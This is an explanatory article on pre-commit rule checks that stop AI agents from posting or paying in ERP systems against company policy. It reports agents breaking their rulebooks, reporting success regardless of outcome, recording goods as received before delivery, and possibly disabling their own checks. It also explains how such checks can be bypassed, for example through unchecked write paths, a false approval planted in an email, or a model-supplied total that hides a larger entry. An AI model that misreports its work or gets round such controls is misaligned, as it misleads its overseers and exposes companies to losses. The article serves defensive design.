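# Checking AI agents' operations against rules before they are committed in business software

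## What a pre-commit check is and which agent errors it addresses

A pre-commit check is a test that a payment or a change to a company's records must pass before it takes lasting effect. The test compares the proposed action with explicit rules, such as a requirement that a manager approve any payment above €10,000. It then allows the action, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, but it has a new use because companies now let AI agents enter invoices, change orders and release payments, and these agents sometimes do things that company policy forbids.

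Most of this work takes place in accounting software and enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems. An ERP system keeps orders, stock, invoices and accounts in one database shared by buyers, warehouse staff and accountants. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software functions one after another, using each result to choose the next call, until it ends the run. An operation is one change to the records, or one payment, as the agent submits it, including its arguments (such as the supplier, the amount and the destination account).

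A program called the rule engine evaluates each operation against the rules and returns allow, hold or block. Hold means the operation waits for a person's decision. The engine doesn't use a language model to evaluate operations, so the same operation against the same records always gets the same result.

### One invoice, from reading to payment

Marlow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, orders 40 pump housings from Norwood Castings under purchase order PO-2291. The warehouse records their delivery. On 2 March Norwood emails invoice NC-4471 for €18,400 (40 housings at €460, before tax), due on 1 April. Marlow's policy is to pay only for goods that have arrived, and only into the bank account on the supplier's file. A manager must approve any payment above €10,000. An agent handles the invoice.

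The agent opens the PDF, extracts the supplier, number, date and amount, and calls a function that creates a draft bill in the ERP system. Then it posts the bill, which means entering €18,400 in the ledger on the debit side of the stock account and on the credit side of accounts payable, the account that shows what Marlow owes its suppliers. Accountants normally correct a posting with a reversing entry, which books the same amounts on the opposite sides, rather than deleting it, so both entries stay visible. When the invoice falls due, the agent releases the payment, the ERP system sends an instruction to the bank, and the bank moves the money. A second posting clears the debt to Norwood.

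| Step | What changes | How to undo it | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the PDF | Nothing in the records | Read it again | Almost none |
| Saving the draft bill | A draft that no account reflects | Edit or delete the draft | Almost none |
| Posting the bill (commit) | Stock and accounts payable | Reversing entry | Staff time and two extra entries; more once the month has closed or a tax return has drawn on the figures |
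| Releasing the payment (commit) | The bank holds an instruction to pay | Cancel at the bank before it executes the instruction | Small if someone notices in time; an instant transfer leaves hardly any time |
| Bank transfer | €18,400 moves to the payee | Ask the payee or the payee's bank to return it | Anything from a few emails to the whole €18,400 |

A commit is the moment when an operation takes lasting effect and other users and systems can rely on it. Database engineers use the word for saving any transaction, including a draft, but drafts don't count as commits here because nobody pays a supplier or reports a profit based on one. NC-4471 has two commit points, the posting and the release of the payment, and there should be a pre-commit check before each. The check before the payment has more at stake because a reversing entry can correct the ledger but can't recover money. If the agent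 has paid into a fraudster's account, asking for the money back may not work.

### Well formed and still forbidden

Suppose the agent submits the payment on 1 April without a manager's approval. The payment function checks that the supplier exists, the invoice is open and the amount is a positive number. These checks pass, so the function sends the instruction and returns a success message. The approval rule is in a policy document, and perhaps also in the agent's prompt, but software reports an error only when a test in its code fails, and the payment function has no test for approval.

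A permissive tool carries out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. The term comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which studied customer-service agents in a simulated airline. The airline's cancellation function may confirm that a booking exists and then cancel it without checking the fare rules on refunds. In the paper's runs with gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool error. In a simulated shop from the same family of tests, by contrast, the cancellation function checks whether the order is still pending, so a forbidden cancellation fails with a message and changes nothing.

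Their remedy is a pre-commit check in its simplest form, a function that takes the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and the current state of the database:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The check g only reads data. If it rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. For the Norwood payment, g would look up the approval record for NC-4471, find none, and reject the call. A rule engine with three outcomes would more sensibly hold the payment until a manager has looked at it. Many ERP systems can require approvals or warn about a repeated invoice number if an administrator turns these features on. A separate check adds little when the function the agent calls already enforces the same rule.

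### A coding agent in an ERP system

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) examined how often agents submit forbidden operations, and of what kind, in Odoo 19, a widely used open-source ERP system. They filled a live but isolated copy with the products, suppliers, price lists and lead times of a fictional company. The agent had a command line, database credentials and short examples of five of Odoo's data structures, and had to work out the rest by writing and running its own scripts. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, at their highest reasoning settings.

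Each task came with an instruction and a rulebook. In one task, a customer wanted 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and a second customer wanted 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent had to allocate stock, order parts and schedule production while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%, minimising procurement costs and leaving the list price unchanged. A separate program then scored the final database against a rubric, which covered whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records to one another and obeyed the rulebook.

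On ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order or picking the cheapest supplier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Over 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, performance broke down as the number of constraints grew. GPT-5's plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower overall. The study is more useful for its description of how the agents failed than for its error rates, because 20 scenarios in one made-up company are too few to estimate the error rate in a real accounts department.

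Under a policy to order only from American suppliers, an agent wrote a script that searched supplier names for words such as "American" or "Northern", although each supplier record had a country field. The agent understood the rule but implemented it badly, which the paper calls a lazy heuristic. In another run, the task was to scrap circuit boards with water damage. The agent assumed they were in a refrigerator that did not exist, found nothing there, and concluded that someone had already thrown them out. Agents also ignored rules. One scheduled scattered days of leave although the rulebook required consecutive days, and in procurement tasks, agents retrieved margin and lead-time requirements correctly but did not apply them. Agents almost always reported success, whatever the outcome.

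Ivanov and colleagues attribute that overconfidence to uneven feedback. A misspelt field name produces an error at once, but Odoo accepts a purchase from the wrong country without one. They also suggest, without testing it, that training on code teaches models to consider a task done once the script runs.

A pre-commit check would catch only some of these failures. A rule that reads the country field on every purchase order blocks the foreign supplier, however the agent chose it. A margin rule also works if the engine can compute the margin from the records. The leave request is harder to catch if the agent submits each day as a separate operation, because each day is harmless alone and the rule has to look at the others. A check can't catch the circuit board failure, because the agent's mistake was to submit no operation. It also doesn't prevent a plan that is legal but needlessly expensive,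 unless the company has a rule about that. A check does help with overconfidence, because a rejection gives the agent an error message that the ERP system does not.

### Error rates in later tests

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), a much larger follow-up by two of the same authors, tested five newer models on 300 generated purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo. The models worked through scripts, a browser, or screenshots with mouse and keyboard. Agents met every hard constraint in 25.9% of the 15,000 attempts across the ten complete configurations. That average includes weak models and clumsy interfaces. The best combination, GPT-5.5 writing its own scripts, met every hard constraint in 59.2% of its attempts.

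Rana and Ivanov's most relevant finding for a rule engine is that agents failed the harder tasks mainly by breaking explicit constraints, which a rule engine can test, and much less by making poor trade-offs. When agents did meet all the constraints, their plans scored 93.4 out of 100 on average for cost and similar goals. In one run, GPT-5.5 worked out that existing stock covered the only order it should accept, but it created a purchase order anyway to be explicit. That order violated the supplier's minimum quantity and listed price, and both faults are visible in that single operation. Many other faults can only be detected with more context. Among the failed attempts of script-writing agents, 68.9% involved goods or production arriving too late for a customer. To catch this, a check has to read the customer's deadline and the rest of the supply plan as well as the order itself. Rana and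 Ivanov's numbers measure the size of the problem but not how much a pre-commit check would reduce it, because they graded only final states and put no check before the commit.

The hardest recent test in accounting proper is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Accountants wrote 160 tasks (reconciling accounts, posting bills, calculating accruals) for ten synthetic companies, with an average of 14 yes-or-no grading criteria per task. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 58.6% on data entry, the category that includes supplier bills. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight of its runs. The benchmark kept tasks on which three earlier models had scored low, so the results reflect difficult work and give little indication of how a model would handle a plain invoice like Norwood's. In *FinBalance* (2026),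 which uses 710 synthetic records, the best of six models got 46% of balance sheets exactly right.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures of the three best models and found that none involved tool use. The models found the right documents and called the functions correctly, but then reasoned badly. Claude Fable 5, for example, took a programme director's report for a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. A check could stop that error if the company records donor authorisations in a separate field and a rule requires that field to be filled. If the authorisation exists only as a letter among other letters, the rule engine has no field to check. The same limit applies to much of what accountants call judgement, such as whether a cost belongs in this year's expenses or on the balance sheet, because both bookings may be permissible in general even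 though only one is right for a particular bill.

### Prompts, model judges and later audits

The easiest alternative to a rule engine is to write the policy into the agent's prompt. This steers the agent before it wastes work on a forbidden plan, and it can convey rules too vague for code, such as "be careful with new suppliers". But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rules, and in the Odoo case study agents broke rules that were in their instructions. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules forcefully would have worked as well as their check, so it is unclear how many of these violations better prompting would prevent.

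They do identify a case that no prompt wording fixes, in which someone gives the agent a false fact. For example, the email with NC-4471 might add that Marlow's finance manager approved the payment on Monday. An agent that follows its prompt perfectly will treat that claim as the required approval and pay. The rule engine checks for the approval record instead of relying on the email.

A second language model can act as judge and review each operation before it goes through. It can assess things a rule engine can't, such as whether "consulting services, March" on an invoice fits the contract, but it also makes errors, and someone has to measure how often. Benchek and colleagues had a model grade answers on 1,687 criteria, and it agreed with the majority vote of three experts in 97.1% of cases. It wrongly passed 28 of the 867 criteria that the answers had failed to meet, or about one in 31.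 This judge graded finished work against narrow questions from experts, and nobody was trying to deceive it, so its error rate does not apply directly to a judge that checks payments. Still, a company that releases thousands of payments a month should not treat a check that misses one violation in 31 as secure. The judge may also be misled by the same email that misled the agent. A rule engine can miss violations too, because a rule is wrong or missing, but it misses the same ones every time, and a programmer can find and fix the problem.

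An audit after the fact has the widest view, because an auditor can look across a year of postings, notice patterns that no rule anticipated and ask people questions. But an audit can't stop an entry from being committed, and every problem it finds carries the costs in the lower rows of the table above. Delay makes this worse, because later entries build on earlier ones. In AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the company Penrose, models closed the monthly books of a real software firm. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models typically stayed within 1% of the human accountants' balances after the first month, but that errors compounded over the following months until balances were more than 15% off, about half a million dollars. Newer models may drift less. A company with a pre-commit check still needs audits to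 find violations that its rules miss and wrong entries that break no rule.

### Clark and Wilson's model

The design goes back to an April 1987 paper by David D. Clark of MIT and David R. Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that work on data security had favoured the confidentiality that the defence establishment needed over the integrity that commercial firms needed. They proposed an integrity policy consisting of well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

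Clark and Wilson use "well-formed" more strictly than programmers do today, when a well-formed request only needs the right fields in the right format. Their well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that keep it valid, just as double-entry bookkeeping requires an equal credit for every debit. Users change protected data only by running programs that someone has certified to preserve validity. The unapproved payment to Norwood is a well-formed request, but it is not a well-formed transaction if valid records include an approval for every large payment. In these terms, a permissive tool is a program that nobody should have certified for that job, and the pre-commit check adds the missing condition from outside the tool.

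Separation of duties means that no single person may carry out a sequence of steps that would result in an undetected fraud. *Commercial Security*, a text from Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, gives the example of a stockroom, where whoever enters new stock should not also check stock out, since that person could adjust both entries to match. At Marlow, one employee would order the housings, another would record their arrival, and a manager would approve the payment. An agent with access to all these functions removes this separation, even if it has no bad intent. In one run that Rana and Ivanov describe, the model GLM-5.1 ordered components and immediately recorded them as received, before any supplier could have delivered them. If those components had been Norwood's housings, the rule "pay only for goods that have arrived" would have allowed the payment because a delivery was on record.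 Another rule can address this by barring the agent that pays from writing the records that justify the payment.

Clark and Wilson require that changes pass only through certified programs. This also rules out the arrangement in the Odoo case study, where the agent held database credentials and could run any script it wrote.

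## Where to place the check

The payment for NC-4471 passes through five pieces of software before it leaves Marlow's account: the agent's own code, a gateway that forwards the agent's calls, the ERP system, its database, and the bank's software. A company can put a pre-commit check in any of them. The position determines which facts the rules can use and how many write paths (routes by which a change can reach the records or the bank) bypass the check.

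### Five positions

The check can go in the agent's own code, which passes the language model's requests on to tools. There it can read everything the agent has read, including the PDF and the emails, and any ERP records that the agent's account can open. It takes little work to write and almost no time to run, but it covers only that agent. A second agent, a spreadsheet import or a script that calls the ERP system directly bypasses it. An agent that can run commands on its own machine may also be able to switch the check off. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a research monitor that hooks into the agent's code and suspends each tool call until a separate policy program returns a verdict. FORGE's guarantee excludes rules that let the agent tamper with the monitor or its policy.

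A gateway is a separate program that receives tool calls from any number of agents and forwards those it allows. A security team can run it on its own server and change the rules without modifying the agents. The gateway has the caller's identity, the tool's name and the arguments, but usually not the business records. It can detect that a call to pay €18,400 for NC-4471 is above €10,000, but it needs extra code to check in the ERP system whether a manager approved the payment. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a preprint on guardrails for agents, puts such code into a reviewed contract for each tool, which can check balances and budgets before the call goes ahead.

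Most of the work of using a gateway is writing and maintaining the rules. The policy that *LEANGUARD* uses for a simulated airline with 14 tools is 288 lines long. Evaluating the rules takes little time by comparison. When Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on simulated customer-service agents (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), the median decision took less than a millisecond and median task time rose by less than 7%. In a much smaller test with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, tasks took 35% to 104% longer. Extra exchanges with the model after the gateway blocked an operation contributed to such delays. Running the gateway on another server adds the time of a network hop to these figures.

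The validation layer of an ERP system is the code that runs when a person or a program saves or posts a record. A rule there can read the purchase order, the delivery, the approval and the supplier's bank account, and it applies to employees as well as agents. The large vendors all let customers add or configure rules at this point:

- In SAP's finance module, an administrator can define a validation, which consists of a condition for when it applies, a test, and a message that can stop the entry.
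- Oracle's payables software places a hold on an invoice that fails validation, for instance because the supplier billed for more goods than arrived, and doesn't pay the invoice while such a hold is in force.
- In Microsoft's Business Central, an extension can run a test just before posting and abort the posting with an error.
- Odoo runs constraints written in Python when code creates or changes a record through its object layer. A script that writes straight to the database in SQL skips them.

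These features apply to an agent with an ERP account just as they do to an employee, provided that the interface the agent uses triggers them. A company should test that for each interface. For agents in particular, SAP's *ERP Automation at scale* advises companies to identify who may override an agent's recommendations and to make every AI-initiated change auditable within the ERP system. The drawbacks of placing the check here are that the rules need specialist programmers or administrators, and that a faulty rule can stop the whole accounts department from working.

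The database itself can enforce constraints (conditions that stored rows must meet, such as no two bills with the same supplier and invoice number) and run triggers (small programs that start when a row changes). These cover almost every route to the records. But an ERP system usually connects to its database under one technical account, so a trigger often can't distinguish an agent's change from an employee's. Vendors may also refuse to support a database that a customer has modified, and customers of cloud-hosted ERP systems often can't modify the database at all. A constraint also can't stop a payment if the ERP system has already sent the instruction to the bank.

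The bank can limit amounts, accept only payees on a list, or require a second person to release a payment. These controls cover every payment order for that account, including orders from systems the company forgot about. But the bank has no record of the pump housings, so it can't check whether they arrived.

| Position | Facts it can read | Write paths that go round it | Who can change it | Cost |
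|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | The agent's documents and messages; ERP records open to its account | Other agents, scripts, imports, ERP screens, the bank's website | The agent's developers; the agent itself if it can edit its own files | Low, but each agent needs its own copy |
| Gateway | Caller, tool, arguments, time; business records only through extra code | Any call that doesn't use the gateway | Security or platform team | One more service to run; rules for each tool |
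| ERP validation layer | Orders, deliveries, approvals, supplier files | Direct database writes; imports that skip validation; the bank's website | ERP administrators and developers | Specialist work; errors affect all users |
| Database constraints and triggers | Stored rows, often without the real user | Administrators who disable them; systems with other databases; the bank's website | Database administrators | Fast to run; hard to maintain across upgrades |
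| Bank or payment network | Payer, payee, amount, date, reference | All ledger postings; other bank accounts and cards | The bank; the company's authorised signatories | Fees, delay and an approver's time |

Marlow's three payment rules all depend on ERP records, so the ERP system is the natural place for them. Requiring a second release at the bank for payments above €10,000 is a sensible backstop, because it still works if someone bypasses the ERP system. A gateway can limit the agent to the few functions that invoice work requires. Marlow could also copy the €10,000 rule into the gateway, but then someone has to keep the copies consistent. If Marlow raises the limit to €15,000 in the ERP system but forgets to update the gateway, the gateway will keep blocking legitimate payments.

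### Complete mediation

A check achieves complete mediation when every write path passes through it. The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that some of those users would write hostile programs, and described a reference monitor that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements:

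1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every attempt.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Control AC-25 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, still sets the same three.

For the second requirement, Anderson adds that a program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test. Suppose Marlow has an old nightly job that posts whatever bills it finds in a shared folder. If the agent can save files in that folder, it can get any bill posted without calling the posting function. Marlow then has to test the job as strictly as the rule engine or change the job so that its bills also go through the check.

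The third requirement rules out treating the whole ERP system as the check. Anderson considered a similar approach for GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that limit while the operating system was working for the program. The operating system itself could be called the monitor, but it has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. ERP systems are far larger, whereas a few dozen rules and the one function that calls them are small enough to test thoroughly.

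Anderson was pessimistic about adding security to a finished system, as a company does when it puts a pre-commit check in front of its ERP system. But he said a query system on an existing computer could be secure if it checked every reference to the data, its users had no other facilities (in particular, no way to write programs), and the people who built and maintained it were trustworthy. An agent that can call only a few checked functions is in the same position as those users, but the agents in the Odoo case study were not, because they had a command line and database credentials.

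Complete mediation does not ensure that the facts used by the rules are true. Palumbo and colleagues make this a separate condition of their guarantee and call it faithful observation. If the agent can edit the supplier file, it can change the bank account listed for Norwood, and the rule that compares the payment with the file will then allow a payment to the wrong payee.

### Finding and closing the other write paths

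The following procedure starts from the records because a list that starts from the agent's tools will miss unintended routes to those records.

1. List the records and accounts to protect, and everything that can change each of them. Marlow's list has the bills and payments in the ledger, the supplier file, the delivery and approval records, and the bank account. The routes to them include ERP screens, programming interfaces, spreadsheet imports, scheduled jobs, database logins and the bank's website.
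2. Compare the list with the logs. Group the last three months of postings and payments by user account and interface. Any entry that fits no route on the list came in by a route that someone forgot.
3. For each route, note which credentials it needs and whether the agent can obtain them. Look in configuration files, saved browser sessions and shared folders, and include any right to create new accounts or keys.
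4. Create a separate ERP account for the checked route, and store its credentials with the check, where the agent can't read them. FORGE's monitor, for example, can insert a credential into a web request itself. A call that goes round the check then arrives without credentials, and the ERP system refuses it.
5. Revoke all the agent's other write credentials, including old keys and open sessions. It can keep read access to the records it needs.
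6. In a test copy of the system, use the agent's environment to attempt a forbidden operation through every route on the list. All the attempts should fail. Repeat this after each upgrade and whenever someone connects a new tool.

Hiding a tool from the agent does not replace the fifth step. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a preprint on policy enforcement at the boundary between agents and tools, points out that a hidden tool may still be callable. The agent might find the tool's name in old documentation or guess it.

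### AgentCore Policy in front of SAP

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway check of this kind. Its agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, includes a gateway for calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway's rule engine, Policy, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). On 1 May, AWS released a connector between agents and SAP (AWS, 2026). On 8 July, according to ERP Today's *AWS Is Giving SAP Agents a Rulebook for ERP Exceptions*, it announced a framework in which one agent reads a company's written procedures and works through exceptions such as blocked invoices and unmatched payments.

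When the agent works alone, it logs in with its own service account. When a person steps in, the system passes that person's identity to SAP. According to Help Net Security's *AWS gives its ERP agent deny-by-default rules and a separate identity*, compliance staff can therefore distinguish the agent's actions from the ones people approved. In the article's example of a rule, the agent may read any purchase order but may post journal entries only below $50,000.

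A company would write the rule in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions. In simplified form, with invented names, the part about journal entries looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"erp-agent",
  action == AgentCore::Action::"post_journal_entry",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance"
)
when { context.input.total < 50000 };
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The last line uses an argument of the call. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. It denies a $62,000 entry here because no permit rule matches, even though no rule forbids large entries. If Marlow's American subsidiary adds a forbid rule for one of its companies, the engine also blocks a $10 entry for that company, even if the permit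 rule matches. The order of the rules makes no difference.

The engine bases its decision on the call and the caller's login token. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that the model can't alter the facts in the token, whereas the tool's arguments come from the model. The $50,000 rule needs a separate total, because a journal entry has several lines and Cedar has no loops to add them up. If the model supplies that total, it can send 6,200 with lines that add up to 62,000, and the gateway will allow the entry. The tool or SAP has to compare the total with the lines. The rule also needs to account for currency, because 50,000 yen is a few hundred dollars.

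AWS's *Schema constraints* adds that rules must fit a schema generated from the gateway's list of tools. AWS's SAP connector lets an agent find services in a catalogue and then create, change or delete many kinds of business object. If such a general-purpose tool accepts a journal entry as one block of text, there is no amount field for a rule to read, and the company will need a dedicated posting tool. AWS also limits each rule to 10 KB, enough for roughly 400 bank account numbers, so checking account numbers against the supplier file belongs in the ERP system.

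Even a short rule can be slightly wrong. One example in AWS's documentation translates the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" as `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. The $50,000 rule also allows two $30,000 entries in place of one for $60,000, because plain Cedar can't refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier events in the same session.

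Protection depends on configuration as well as rules. A policy engine with no rules denies everything, but a gateway with no policy engine lets callers use any of its tools once they have logged in, as Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns. AWS says the engine also has a testing mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. If a company forgets to switch modes after a trial, the engine will keep logging denials without blocking the operations.

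### Claims and evidence

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises deterministic enforcement "with strong guarantees" for every agent action, provided it goes through the gateway. The SAP connector can create, update and delete finance documents. AWS's description of it covers logins, private networks and logs of every call, but no policy engine. If an agent can call the connector directly, the $50,000 rule never runs. The company therefore has to make the connector refuse every caller except the gateway, and make SAP refuse the agent's account on all other interfaces.

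AWS also offers an analysis tool that translates Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and detects problems such as a rule that can never allow anything or one that allows everything. The tool can prove facts about the rules, but whether every call is checked against them depends on the company's network and credentials.

There is little evidence from outside AWS. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, by a consultancy, demonstrates a refund limit with a small script on the preview version. This helps with learning the product but is not relevant to SAP. Help Net Security and ERP Today relay AWS's description and report no tests of their own. Both mention one customer, a manufacturer with more than $250 million in custom tooling purchases, whose agent creates parked journal entries for the finance department to approve. Parked entries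 are drafts, so people make the commit in this deployment. The $50,000 limit is only an example of a rule a team could write, and neither article names a company that relies on one. FORGE's results support the general approach of checking each call outside the model, but they come from simulated tasks and a different rule engine.

### When the check belongs inside the tool

Sometimes the best place for a rule is the function that makes the change. For example, a payment function can take only an invoice number. It looks up the supplier's bank account, the open amount, the delivery and the approval in the ERP system, and pays only if they are in order. The agent can't send the money to the wrong account, because the function has no argument for an account. The agent can still choose the wrong invoice, but that invoice must pass the same tests.

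A separate check for the same rule is redundant if three conditions hold. Every write path, including the screens employees use, has to end in this function. The function has to be able to read all the facts the rule needs. The company has to be able to change the function, or at least test that the vendor's version enforces the rule. A function in the ERP system can often meet the first condition, but a wrapper written for the agent usually can't, because employees and imports don't call it. Unlike a gateway, the ERP function can also test the facts and write the result in one database transaction, which leaves no gap between decision and write.

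Permissions on data often work this way already. In one design from AWS, an agent queries Salesforce, a customer database, with a token that carries the user's rights. Salesforce returns only the records the user may see, so the agent's code makes no access decision. AWS describes a similar login for SAP, in which SAP itself validates the user's token.

The main argument against putting rules in tools is that the rules become hard to audit once a company has dozens of tools with a few rules in each. AWS gives this as a reason for a central gateway. The argument is strongest for rules that apply only to agents, such as a ban on posting outside office hours, because employees use the same functions. Some rules also need facts from several systems. If Marlow wants to limit the agent to €50,000 a day across supplier payments in the ERP system and purchases on a company card, neither payment function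 has the full total, so a separate check has to track it.

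## Rules that stop duplicate postings and payments

A company can pay a debt twice because its software sends the same payment request twice, or because someone enters the same invoice twice and the software processes each copy as new. But many payments that look like duplicates are correct, such as equal monthly rent payments. These cases need separate rules because the fact that distinguishes a repeat from a new debt is different in each case.

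| Case | Example at Marlow Pumps | Fact that settles it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, sent twice | The reply to the €18,400 payment gets lost and the software sends the request again | Both requests carry the same key | Carry out each key once |
| One invoice, entered twice | Norwood sends a reminder with a copy of NC-4471, and the agent posts it as NC-4471-R | Both bills describe the same debt | Compare each new bill with earlier bills |
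| Two debts that look alike | Rent of €6,500 for March and again for April | The payments cover different months | Allow one payment per month |

### One request, sent twice

Suppose Marlow's payment function sends the instruction for NC-4471 to a payment provider and gets no answer. Marlow can't tell whether the request never arrived or the provider paid Norwood and the connection broke before the reply got through. Marlow may pay Norwood twice if it sends the request again, or not at all if it gives up.

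An idempotency key solves this problem. It is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and skip the second payment. *Idempotent requests* describes the version used by Stripe, a large payment provider. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a common format for all web services. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that writes internet standards, and it expired on 18 April 2026, so each provider still defines the details in its own documentation.

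With a key, the Norwood payment goes like this:

1. The payment function creates a payment record in the ERP system, P-0871, and saves the key `P-0871-1` with it before sending anything.
2. It sends the amount, the payee and the key to the provider.
3. The provider finds no earlier request with this key, so it pays Norwood.
4. The provider saves its reply under the key.
5. The connection breaks, and the reply never reaches Marlow.
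6. The function waits a little and sends the same request with the same key.
7. The provider finds the key, checks that the details match the original request, and returns the saved reply without paying again.
8. The function records the payment in the ERP system.

If the first request never arrived, the sixth step delivers it for the first time and Norwood still gets one payment. If the provider is still working on the first request, Jena and Dalal want the provider to return a conflict error. The function should then wait and try again with the same key. If a request reuses a key with a different amount, the provider should reject it. Otherwise an agent that reused an old key for a new payment would get back the old success message, even though the new payment had not been made.

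Some error messages are also ambiguous. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that after a server error with code 500, the payment may or may not have gone through. An agent that treats this error as a failed payment and tries again with a new key may pay twice. Retrying with the same key doesn't settle the question in version 1 of Stripe's interface, because Stripe saves the error like any other reply and returns it again. Stripe advises looking up the payment and not using a new key until the outcome of the first attempt is clear. Marlow can make the payment easier to find by including P-0871 in the request as a reference.

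Providers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and uses a 30-day window in version 2. Lead Bank, an American bank, keeps them for 48 hours. *Idempotency* (2024), a page by the payment provider Checkout.com, gives 24 hours for live payments but only 120 seconds in the test environment. Once a key expires, the provider treats a repeated request as new. With a 24-hour key, a payment job that crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday morning could therefore pay twice. To prevent this, the job has to store the time of the first attempt and, if the key has expired, leave the payment for someone to reconcile.

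### Who should create the key

The sender creates the key, but when an agent makes the payments, preventing duplicates depends on which part of the sender's software creates it. Stripe's software libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, but this only covers retries within one library call. An agent usually retries by reading the error message and calling the payment function again. This starts a new library call with a new key, so the provider makes a second payment. For retries across separate calls or restarts, Stripe tells developers to store one key for the operation and send it with every attempt.

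The payment function should derive the key from an existing record rather than let the language model write it, because the model may generate a new key each time. Stripe gives a shopping cart's ID as an example. For Marlow, the right record is the planned payment rather than the invoice, because Marlow might pay one invoice in two instalments and each needs its own key.

The last digit of `P-0871-1` counts attempts. It should increase only after someone has confirmed that the previous attempt failed permanently, for instance because Norwood had closed the account. Without that digit, a corrected payment would reuse the old key, and the provider would reject it or return the old error.

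If an ERP system's posting function doesn't accept idempotency keys, the pre-commit check can keep its own table of keys and results, and return the stored result when it receives the same key again.

### A new key for an old debt

Idempotency keys catch only repeats of the same request. If the agent creates a second payment record for NC-4471, the function will derive a new key, and the provider will not reject the payment as a duplicate.

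*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a research system with a pre-commit check that makes this distinction. In one example, an agent arranging a trip submits a hotel deposit of 250.00, then submits it again, changing only the key for the payment provider. The check rejects the second charge or passes it on for reconciliation, because the proposed charge also names the obligation it would pay (the deposit for that hotel booking) and a payment for that obligation already exists.

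The example only illustrates the design. Chang and Geng say their experiments did not cover duplicate charges at a provider. They did test the storage layer with 128 attempted writes, half of them duplicate, stale or malformed. The layer rejected all 64 bad writes, while a log without constraints accepted them. Because the comparison log had no protection, this result shows only that the constraints worked as written.

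Copying the example literally would also leave a weakness, because the agent submits the obligation's name, and an agent that changes the provider's key could change that name too. The rule engine should instead work out the obligation from the company's records. For a bill already in the ledger, it can take the open amount, subtract payments already sent, and block anything above the remainder. Two instalments of €9,200 for NC-4471 then pass, and a third payment fails.

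A new bill has no such record yet, so the engine has to recognise the invoice by its contents. A business key is the set of fields that identifies the real obligation. For an invoice, these are usually the supplier and the invoice number, often with the amount or date.

The engine should test the idempotency key before the business key. Suppose the agent posts invoice NC-4471, the reply gets lost, and the agent retries. The idempotency key lets the engine recognise the retry and return the original result. If the engine tested the business key first, it would reject the retry as a duplicate invoice, and the agent might try to get round the error even though the original posting had succeeded.

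### What ERP systems compare

Before writing a duplicate-invoice rule, a company should find out what its ERP system's own check covers. According to a support engineer at SAP, the check in SAP's invoice software always compares supplier and currency, and an administrator can add the company code, the invoice date and the reference (the supplier's invoice number). Without the reference, the check compares the amount instead. Another SAP article confirms that in the cloud edition, an invoice counts as a duplicate only if every selected field matches. If the reference is selected, an invoice entered as NC4471 therefore doesn't match one entered as NC-4471.

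SAP's support articles differ on the rest. The article on the cloud edition lists the gross amount among the fields that always count, but another says the amount is not part of the standard check. In one case SAP describes, a €200 invoice triggered the duplicate message because a €100 invoice had the same reference and date. SAP's *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check* says the check ignores cancelled invoices, but the article that excludes the amount describes a corrected invoice that the system rejected because it had the same number as the cancelled original. Some of these differences may come from different versions or screens, which is another reason to test the interface the agent will use.

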